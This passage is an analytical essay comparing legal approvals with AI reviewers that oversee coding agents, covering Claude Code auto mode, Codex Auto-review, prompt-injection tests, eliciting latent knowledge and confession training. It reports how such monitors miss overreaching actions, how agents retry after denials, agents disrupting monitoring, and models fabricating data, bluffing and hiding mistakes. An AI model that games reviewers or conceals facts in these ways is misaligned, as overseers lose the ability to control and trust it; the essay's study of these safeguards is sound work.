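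The figures on lawyers don't show whether New York needs a stricter rule either. NYCLA reports 148 criminal convictions of New York lawyers from 2015 to 2019, only four of them for federal money laundering. The average had fallen to 30 a year from 41 in the previous period. NYCLA took this as a sign that New York had no problem for a stricter rule to solve. But the duty to inquire is meant to help lawyers whose clients use them without their knowledge, and those lawyers normally commit no crime, so they wouldn't appear in conviction figures. The fall also came before the ABA amended its rule, so it can't be evidence that the amendment works.

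States are adopting the duty at different times, which would allow a fair comparison if anyone could measure how much clients tell their lawyers. Until someone can, it seems wise to check the important facts directly and use signed statements mainly to establish responsibility.

### Verification by an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can check a fact directly if it has permission to read the system where the fact is recorded. Much as in the auditors' rule about control, the reviewer should choose which records to open, send the query itself and receive the result without the agent handling it. An agent that supplies the link to an inventory, for example, could link to an old copy. If the agent can edit the inventory, reading it directly proves little, and the reviewer needs a source that the agent can't change, such as the supplier's delivery records.

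An AI agent can also make a written representation. It could list the searches it ran, the results it left out of the request and any reason it found to doubt the plan. An auditor can compare that list with the agent's log, which is easier than establishing what a human manager had read.

The threat of prison doesn't carry over to an AI system, which can't serve a sentence or pay a fine from its own money. But Rule 13b2-2 would probably still cover an officer who told an AI agent to send the auditor a false figure, because it applies to directors and officers who act "directly or indirectly". A company can copy section 418 by having a named employee sign a statement that the agent can search every relevant system, that its instructions don't discourage disclosure, and that the employee knows of no material fact the reviewer lacks. The employee could lose his job and reputation if the statement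 were false, so he has a reason to check it before signing.

### Approvals that depend on their facts

However carefully an advisor checks, some facts will remain unverified. A conditional approval lists them so that everybody can see what would undo it.

For some kinds of formal opinion, Circular 230 once required tax lawyers to set out all the relevant facts and list their factual assumptions in a separate section (New York State Bar Association, 2020). The Treasury withdrew these rules in 2014, by which time many people considered them unworkable, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The rules had also led advisers to put a standard disclaimer on their emails. A separate list of assumptions is still a good idea for an important opinion, but a company that demands one for every minor question will probably get a standard disclaimer instead.

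The IRS gives conditional approvals called private letter rulings. A taxpayer describes a transaction, usually before carrying it out, and the IRS replies in writing how the tax law applies to it. The taxpayer must declare under penalty of perjury that the facts are true, correct and complete. The taxpayer must also disclose any earlier requests about the same or a similar issue, including withdrawn ones. When a taxpayer withdraws a request, the IRS tells the officials who may audit that taxpayer. Both practices discourage advisor shopping.

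The IRS normally doesn't verify the facts before ruling. If it later decides a ruling was wrong, it will usually still honour the ruling for a taxpayer who relied on it in good faith. The taxpayer loses that protection if the request misstated or omitted a fact on which the ruling depended, or if the actual facts were materially different. The IRS doesn't have to prove an intent to mislead. An examiner who audits the tax return can check whether the facts were accurate and whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction as described.

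The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission offer less protection. In a no-action letter, they say that they would not recommend enforcement against a plan on the facts described in the request. They usually warn that different facts might lead to a different answer. The letter doesn't bind the commission or the courts, so an investor could still sue. But the commission publishes the request with the reply, so competitors and former employees can notice a false or missing fact.

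By contrast, the CIA's files stayed secret, so outsiders couldn't check the conditions in the 2002 interrogation memo.

### Writing the approval

Suppose the factory manager asks again and gives the lawyer all the facts. The lawyer refuses, so the manager cuts the order from 900 litres to 600 and sends a new request. A good approval could say:

- **Action covered:** The factory may keep up to 600 litres of lacquer thinner in the new storeroom without a fire permit.
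- **Facts relied on:** The paint shop holds 300 litres and no other building holds any. The lawyer took these figures from the site inventory on 3 March.
- **Facts not checked:** The lawyer has not visited the site and assumes that the inventory is complete.
- **Expiry:** This approval ends on 3 June.
- **Events that require a new request:** An order that would bring the site total above 900 litres, a new building on the site, or a change in the fire rules.
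- **Earlier requests:** On 2 March the lawyer refused a request to store 900 litres, because the site total would have been 1,200.

The description of the action should be narrow enough that no one can apply the approval to a different plan, as the CIA did when it used the memo for other prisoners. A later reader can use the source and date of each fact to judge how far to trust it. The reader can also see from the list of earlier requests that the manager reduced the order and didn't just find a more agreeable lawyer.

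A lawyer can specify events, such as a large delivery, that cancel an approval at once, but only events the lawyer thought of in advance. An expiry date also limits the damage from changes that nobody foresaw. If such changes happen at random and about once a year on average, the chance that none has happened is 78% after three months and 37% after twelve. The right expiry period depends on how often the facts change, so an approval for a busy chemical store needs a shorter period than one for a lease.

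The lawyer should send the approval to the paint shop foreman as well as the manager, because the foreman might order the thinner that breaks the condition. Each condition should also have a person or system responsible for checking it. Advisors have an incentive to add conditions that protect themselves, and an approval with forty conditions may leave the agent with nothing it can safely rely on.

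### Conditions that software can enforce

Conditions can work better for an AI agent than for a person, because software can check many of them before the agent acts. The factory's purchasing system could add each new order to the current site total and block any order that would take the total above 900 litres. The agent would have to return to the reviewer with the new figures. The system could also cancel the approval on its expiry date and fill in the list of earlier refusals from its own records rather than from the agent's account.

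The check has to cover the whole plan. An agent could split one large order into several small ones, so the system must add them together. Two agents could also order at the same moment. If the site holds 700 litres and each agent orders 200, either order alone brings the total to 900 and passes, but both bring it to 1,100, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the first order's quantity as soon as it accepts that order.

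Some conditions still need judgement, because software can compare litres with a limit but can't easily tell whether the agent has learned something that makes the inventory doubtful. A lawyer has good reason to think hard about such conditions, since they may have to pay for the client's losses if their opinion is careless. An AI reviewer doesn't face that risk, so the company should put a person in charge of the standard conditions and have them look at any approval that depends on a fact no system can check.

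## Choosing what an AI reviewer is shown

An AI reviewer works from whatever text the surrounding software passes to it. The developer of that software therefore decides what goes into the record, and can take some of that decision away from the agent. Suppose the factory's AI agent wants to order 600 litres of lacquer thinner. The developer could give the reviewer any of five records, or a mixture of them:

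| Record | Who controls the facts | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent | Anything the agent left out or never looked up |
| The whole transcript | The agent, which chooses what to open and writes much of the text, and outsiders whose web pages and emails it reads | Facts in files the agent never opened |
| Only the user's instructions and the agent's actions | The user, and the agent for the actions | What the agent learned, and where it got the details in its actions |
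| System state that the software fetches | Whoever maintains the system and whoever chose what to fetch | Anything nobody thought to fetch |
| The reviewer's own read access | The reviewer chooses what to open, but anyone who can edit the files controls their contents | Time, and protection from misleading text in the files |

The agent's summary is the manager's email again. It can explain what the order is for, but the agent chooses every fact in it.

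A transcript contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it runs) and the tool outputs (what those commands return). The paint shop's delivery note and inventory each appear in the transcript only if the agent opened them.

The reviewer may also overlook a fact it has been shown. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where overlooking a single fact could make a refund wrong. One such fact, a change to the promised delivery dates, was in a memo with a harmless-looking title. Five supervising models followed 87 runs, saw each irreversible action before it happened, and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards but the weakest at preventing the failures live, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A model diagnosing a failed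 run already knows that something went wrong, so an AI that is good at auditing past approvals may be a poor choice for approving new actions.

A reviewer shown only the instructions and actions reads the order itself, which leaves little room for a flattering description. But it isn't shown what else is on the site. The software could look up the inventory and attach the 300-litre figure without involving the agent, if someone had foreseen that the inventory would matter.

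Some evidence supports giving a reviewer its own access. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an OpenAI model that reviewed proposed changes to software. A reviewer that could read the whole project and run its code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the change. Finding bugs differs from granting permission, but the reason for the improvement probably applies to both. A change can look fine by itself and break something elsewhere in the project, just as 900 litres looks legal if the paint shop isn't counted.

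Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI reviewers to check what their coding agents do, and they have chosen very different records.

### Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before doing either by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who see many of them tend to stop paying attention. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

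The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without the classifier's review, partly because the user can inspect the edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

The classifier's record consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also includes a file of standing instructions for the project. The software removes everything the agent wrote in prose, including its descriptions of its own commands, and everything the commands returned. Anthropic gives a reason for each removal:

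- **The agent's prose.** The agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic wants the classifier to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said."
- **Tool outputs.** A web page or file may contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to hijack any model that reads it. A classifier that never reads the page is much harder to hijack this way. It can still block an attempt to send passwords to an unknown website, because the user didn't ask for that, whatever the page said.

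The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. Suppose a user who shares a computing cluster with colleagues says "cancel my job". The agent looks up the running jobs and sends a command to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The classifier is shown the command but not the result of the lookup, so it can't check whether the agent found the name in the list or made it up. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic accepts this drawback in order to resist injections, and instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

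That rule is sensible for deletions, but the missing information matters more in a consultation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software also removes read-only lookups, such as file reads and searches. The classifier would therefore have no record of whether the factory's agent had opened the delivery note before placing its order. A reviewer can infer something from what an agent leaves out only if it is shown what the agent had seen.

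This description applies to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of their normal exchange with the agent's model.

### Anthropic's evidence for a short record

Anthropic tested other record formats on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier performed worse when the record included the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic attributes this to the longer record being harder for the classifier to read and giving the agent more chances to present its actions favourably. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as well.

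This evidence is useful because it compares records directly, but it is limited. Anthropic published no figures for the formats it rejected, and a difference of two or three cases among 52 could easily be chance. It also reported only the combined effect of adding messages and tool outputs, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the harm, and tool outputs alone might have helped.

Anthropic reported that, with the format it chose, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions (about 40) and missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions (about nine). Because that second sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

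The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The slower second stage removed about 95% of those false alarms but let through roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions.

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage and compare record formats, so the classifier might do worse on new cases.

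In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent then tried to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history. The CIA similarly stretched an approval for one prisoner to cover others. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier doesn't solve this problem, because the user's own words were ambiguous.

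### Adding facts the agent doesn't supply

A command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the system. For example, "git reset --hard" restores a project to its last saved version, which does no damage unless there is unsaved work. Before such a command runs, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work without involving the agent and shows the classifier the result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about its environment, including unsaved work, whether a code repository is public or private, and rules for handling sensitive data. Across the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had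 never seen, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks that Anthropic hadn't studied are the fairer test. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of these attacks too, it would now miss just under 8% (about 6% + 0.02 × 88%). So the improvement wasn't confined to the attacks Anthropic had studied. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new facts and how much from the new rules. The attacks were also more malicious than Claude's normal behaviour, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

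A fact has to reach the classifier by a route that the agent doesn't control. If the agent checks whether a repository is public, the answer is a tool output, and the software removes it before the classifier sees the record. The user can state the fact instead, or an organisation can describe its trusted servers and sensitive data in its settings, in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code ignores such descriptions in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself exceptions. A developer building a legal reviewer should be equally careful about where to store the facts.

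### People against the classifier

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

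The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people who click through a long series of requests make poor reviewers. However, the testers had nothing to lose, and an engineer working on a live customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment also compared human reviewers with a classifier, without varying what the classifier was shown, so it can't show whether the classifier would have done better or worse if it had seen the agent's explanations.

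### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands without network access. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends requests for approval to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI wanted automatic review because frequent approval requests led some users to turn off the sandbox altogether. Others approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI gave the decision to a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. A reviewer with one narrow job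 is also easier to test and improve.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that gets a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does.

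This reviewer could see that the job list had returned "abc123", so it has much of the information that Anthropic gives up. But text written by the agent, or by strangers whose web pages the agent has read, can also reach the reviewer. OpenAI has said more about why it uses a separate reviewer than about why it chose this record. The read-only checks are meant to fill gaps, and the 2025 study of code review supports that idea, but they help only if the reviewer runs them. If the factory's agent never opened the inventory, the reviewer would have to think of opening it.

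OpenAI's illustration of how the system works starts with 10,000 actions:

1. The agent carries out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review.
2. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven.
3. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue.
4. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

The user is therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. This is much more convenient, but the illustration doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This tests whether the reviewer obstructs users' work, but users' approvals are a poor guide to safety if people seldom read what they approve.

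The safety tests used partly synthetic cases, because real traffic contains few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions in a set of prompt-injection cases. The denial rate fell to 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

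Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that their own testers sometimes misled it. They also say it isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

OpenAI has since extended the approach beyond coding. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check on always-on agents that work across a user's apps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that the company changed one of its review checks in October 2026, after two internal incidents showed that coding agents could disrupt the monitoring of their behaviour.

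### Why the scores can't be ranked

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions and OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7%, but the tests differed too much to show that OpenAI's is better. Anthropic tested 52 real actions, while OpenAI tested synthetic ones. Each company also used its own definition of overreach, ran different models and sent different kinds of action to review. Anthropic's later experimental result of 89% isn't comparable with its earlier 83% catch rate either, because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous.

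One later test did use the same attacks on both products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and published the results in August 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference seems to come from the agents themselves. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average and against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time. Auto-review cut the successes by about two-thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. For these reasons, the test provides very little evidence about which record is better.

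### Denials and overrides

An agent can try again after being denied, so both products limit repeated denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops working on the user's current request after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

These limits stop an agent from trying forever, but they allow several attempts. At the 10% error rate used earlier for advisor shopping, and assuming mistakes are independent, an agent would have a 27% chance of at least one wrong approval in three attempts and 88% in 20. Both products also count denials of unrelated actions together. A legal reviewer should keep a separate count for each plan and carry it over to new sessions.

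The limit matters most when no user is present. Anthropic's March post said Claude Code would end an unattended run when it reached the limit. The November documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. A company that leaves agents unattended may want to add its own limit.

Repeated denials can also indicate a poor record. Anthropic says they usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. If a reviewer keeps refusing the factory's orders because it doesn't know the site total, the developer should supply the total rather than loosen the rules.

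After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. In most sessions, Claude Code gives only the name of the rule. A fuller explanation helps an honest agent find a safer method, but it also makes advisor shopping easier for a less honest one. OpenAI reports that its agent finds a safer method after more than half of denials, and the company watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

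A user can override some denials, but only narrowly. In Codex, the user can approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewer sees this approval and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, and no message from the user can authorise actions in the most serious category, which includes sending private data outside the organisation.

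Claude Code's users can also set conditions, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces the condition until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the user has finished the review. But the condition exists only in the conversation, and the software may lose it when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any condition that must hold. The conditions in a legal approval should also be recorded somewhere more permanent than the conversation.

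### From single actions to a whole plan

Both products judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. They also consider some context. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and it checks a task before the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, because the main agent's instructions would otherwise look like the user's. That check could catch a task the user never asked for, but it wouldn't give the reviewer any information about the paint shop.

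A legal reviewer needs to see more than a safety reviewer does. Suppose an employee of the debt-collection firm tells its agent to text everybody on the list, and the agent runs the command that sends 40,000 messages. A safety reviewer could reasonably approve, because the user explicitly asked for this and the command deletes nothing and leaks no secrets. But the message is unlawful because of the date of the list and the April demands taken together.

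Anthropic's record would give the classifier neither fact unless the user or other software had supplied it. OpenAI's might give the reviewer both if the agent had opened the right files, but the reviewer would still have to connect them and apply the relevant law.

Published tests of AI reviewers that decide legal questions are scarce. The closest is probably *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), which tests whether an AI system correctly decides if someone may use a person's licensed likeness. The system can allow the use, block it or request verification. One measure is how much more often it allows authorised uses than unauthorised ones. A system that allowed 95% of authorised uses and 90% of unauthorised ones would be making almost no use of the authorisation in its record. The same measure would suit the debt-collection reviewer if half the cases included the April demands. However,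 whether someone may use a likeness is a narrower question than whether a whole plan is legal.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) moves the review earlier. After reading a plan it intends to carry out, the agent checks for unresolved choices with serious consequences and asks about them before starting the work that depends on them. This should help with honest confusion, but it relies on the agent to notice the problem.

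People also seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about style or method rather than safety. Even so, a person's time is probably better spent reviewing one plan than 50 commands.

For a whole plan, the developer could combine several of the five records and label where each part came from. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a review screen separate the facts that software has verified from the summaries that a model has supplied. It would keep the raw sources behind separate access, with a log of who opens them. The debt-collection reviewer's record could contain:

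- **From the user:** the original instructions in full, with any limits the user set.
- **From the agent:** the exact message, the list of recipients and every step of the plan, including steps it gave to sub-agents.
- **From the firm's systems:** the date of the list, the number of no-contact demands since then, and whether anyone has removed those people.
- **From the log:** the name of each file the agent opened, and when.
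- **From the agent, marked as unverified:** its explanation of why the plan is lawful.

The file names would restore some of the information that Anthropic's format loses, without exposing the reviewer to everything in the files. Claude Code already allows something similar, in that an organisation's own software can attach a note to the result of a command, and the classifier sees the note but not the result. The software could use such a note to confirm that "abc123" came from the list of this user's jobs.

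The hardest choice is whether to show the reviewer the agent's explanation, which may contain a fact that nobody else has or a persuasive excuse. The reviewer could decide once without it and again with it. If the explanation turns a refusal into an approval, the reviewer should check the deciding fact at its source. This roughly doubles the work of a review, which seems reasonable for a plan that affects 40,000 people but excessive for a routine command.

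Researchers have begun to design tests that could compare such records. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes giving human reviewers a code change alone, the full record of the agent's work, or extracted evidence that separates the agent's claims from the results of checks. The main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) measures the effect of review itself by sending the agent's proposed tool calls to a reviewer with probability one half each time. A company could similarly attach the date of the list to a randomly chosen half of its test requests and compare how many unlawful plans the reviewer approves with and without the date.

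## Making it safe for the agent to disclose

A reviewer who can read every file in a company may still lack the fact that determines whether a request is lawful. Suppose the debt-collection firm lets its AI agent choose which debtors to sue. The agent asks the reviewer for approval to text the 1,200 people who demanded no contact, telling them that the firm intends to take them to court. The law allows that message if the firm really intends to sue, but not if the agent only wants to frighten people into paying. The list, the wording and the dates are the same either way, and no file records whether the agent plans to sue.

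### Why penalties teach an agent to withhold

If the agent admits that it has no plan to sue, the reviewer refuses to approve the message and the agent fails its task. If it keeps quiet, the message is sent and brings in the money. Training reinforces whichever answer scores better, and a penalty for concealment changes the score only when someone discovers it.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this kind of reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, small language models judged short computer programs. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the program fail, which software can test, or answer "correct" and earn a reward without any check. Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a faulty program, bluffing with "correct" always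 earns b, while the honest answer earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive training when pr is greater than b. One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

The rule held up well in seven sets of experiments. Honesty never collapsed when pr was above b. It often did when pr was below b, though some models improved fast enough to recover. Rewarding the honest answer too much also did harm. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

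When an agent consulting an advisor says "I know of no other relevant facts", a reviewer can seldom disprove it. If a company doesn't reward unfavourable disclosures, it should expect few of them, but if it rewards them too generously, agents will probably invent some.

Models have already hidden facts this way. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had failed to find some data, made up plausible historical values and concealed this until someone asked directly, as Li Jia (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Another model wrote itself instructions, in its own summaries, to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI said it was strengthening the penalties for some of the behaviour it had found. That may help, but Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) warns that a model trained against penalties may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid being caught.

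### Eliciting latent knowledge

Getting an agent to reveal what only it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which O'Keefe ran into with his Counselor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People judge the AI's plans by what the camera will show, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera looks fine to them. The AI can predict the camera's picture only because it has worked out what will happen in the room, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

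The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions, using simple cases in which people are sure of the truth. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two quite different systems would pass this training:

- **The direct translator** looks up what the AI knows and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

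The translator and the simulator both give the right answer whenever people can see the truth. When the camera misleads people, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it copies those mistakes.

A simulator would be useless in a consultation. If the reviewer asked whether the firm means to sue, the simulator would infer the answer from the file, so the reviewer would learn nothing beyond what was already in the record.

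Five years later the problem remains unsolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The honest agent and the simulator behave identically in training, so the feedback can't favour one over the other. The theorem doesn't show that training will usually fail, and it leaves open methods that examine the model's internals.

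Those methods have had some success. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a simple classifier they had fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff. But the methods can also fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and found that further training can leave them with blind spots for particular concepts, possibly the ones an auditor needs.

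Asking in a different way also helps. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. Showing a model examples of truthful answers, or fine-tuning it on honesty in unrelated subjects, made its answers more truthful. Asking the model to classify its own answers as true or false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. No method removed the false answers entirely.

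ARC is now trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, so that researchers could predict when its outputs will stop being truthful. Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that broadly surpasses people makes ARC's work obsolete. A company that needs approvals this year has to rely on incentives instead.

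### The lawyer's answer

Lawyers also depend on facts that only the client has, and attorney-client privilege encourages clients to reveal them. The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug company, had made payments for the benefit of foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and other employees. The Internal Revenue Service then demanded the answers and the interview notes.

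A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior managers who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. In its view, the privilege protects what people tell the lawyer as well as the advice the lawyer gives. The justices also wrote that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The protection has to be predictable because people decide whether to talk before any court has ruled.

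The privilege covers what people tell the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The government could still question Upjohn's employees about the payments. Similarly, an inspector can count the drums in the paint shop, whatever the manager has told the factory's lawyer.

Under the crime-fraud exception, clients lose attorney-client privilege if they use the lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud that they are planning or still carrying out. The exception depends on the client's purpose. A debt collector keeps the privilege if he asks whether an empty threat to sue is legal and drops the idea when told it isn't, but loses it if he asks how to word the threat so that regulators won't notice. Once there is some evidence of wrongdoing, a judge can read the disputed messages in private to decide whether the exception applies. The client can also give up the privilege by relying on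 the advice in court.

### Whether society gains from the secrecy

Kaplow and Shavell doubted in 1989 that confidentiality helps society as much as it helps clients. Confidentiality makes legal advice more attractive, but this benefits society only if the advice itself does. During a lawsuit, a client who can speak freely to a lawyer may learn which documents to withhold from the court, and the court then decides with worse information.

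*Upjohn* contains the reply that the privilege leaves the other side no worse off than if the conversation had never taken place, because without the privilege the client would have kept quiet. That is persuasive for clients who talk only because of the privilege, but it fails for clients who need advice badly enough to talk anyway, since the privilege then only hides a conversation that would have happened without it. Kaplow and Shavell's objection is also weaker for advice given before an act, because a lawyer who learns about an empty threat in time can stop it.

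The developer of an AI agent can run the same agent on the same plans, with and without protection for what it discloses, to see whether the protection makes it disclose more. Courts can't easily run a similar test to find out how many clients would talk without the privilege.

### Confessions

The training method closest to privilege is one that OpenAI calls confessions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce a second output after its main answer. The second output is a report with three parts:

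1. every instruction, constraint and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the model's report only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where callers can turn themselves in and still keep the loot.

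OpenAI trained the model to confess on about a quarter of the examples and to do its ordinary tasks on the rest. The two kinds of training stay separate because using confessions to punish the behaviour they reveal would select for dishonest models as well as honest, well-behaved ones, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

The model could also try to cheat the reward for confessing. Barak and colleagues argue that reporting truthfully is usually easier. If a false report fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average whenever the judge can verify it more than half the time. A model that has cheated can normally point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

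Researchers tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence for faults that are simple to point out, but some faults are harder to explain. If a judge would accept a clean report 99% of the time but would follow a true account of a subtle trick only 95% of the time, the model can expect more reward for hiding the trick.

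### What the 4.4% means

OpenAI reported an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. Quartz misread it as the share of violations that the model failed to confess. If the model broke instructions in 10% of cases, it failed to confess 44% of its violations.

The useful number for an advisor is how often the model confesses when it has committed a violation. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, that rate was at least 50% in 11 of 12 evaluations, so many violations may have gone unconfessed. The rate was higher in five tests for hallucination (inventing facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. The published percentages for all outcomes add up to only 95.3%, so the model confessed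 to between 84% and 94% of its hallucinations, depending on which outcomes the missing cases belong to.

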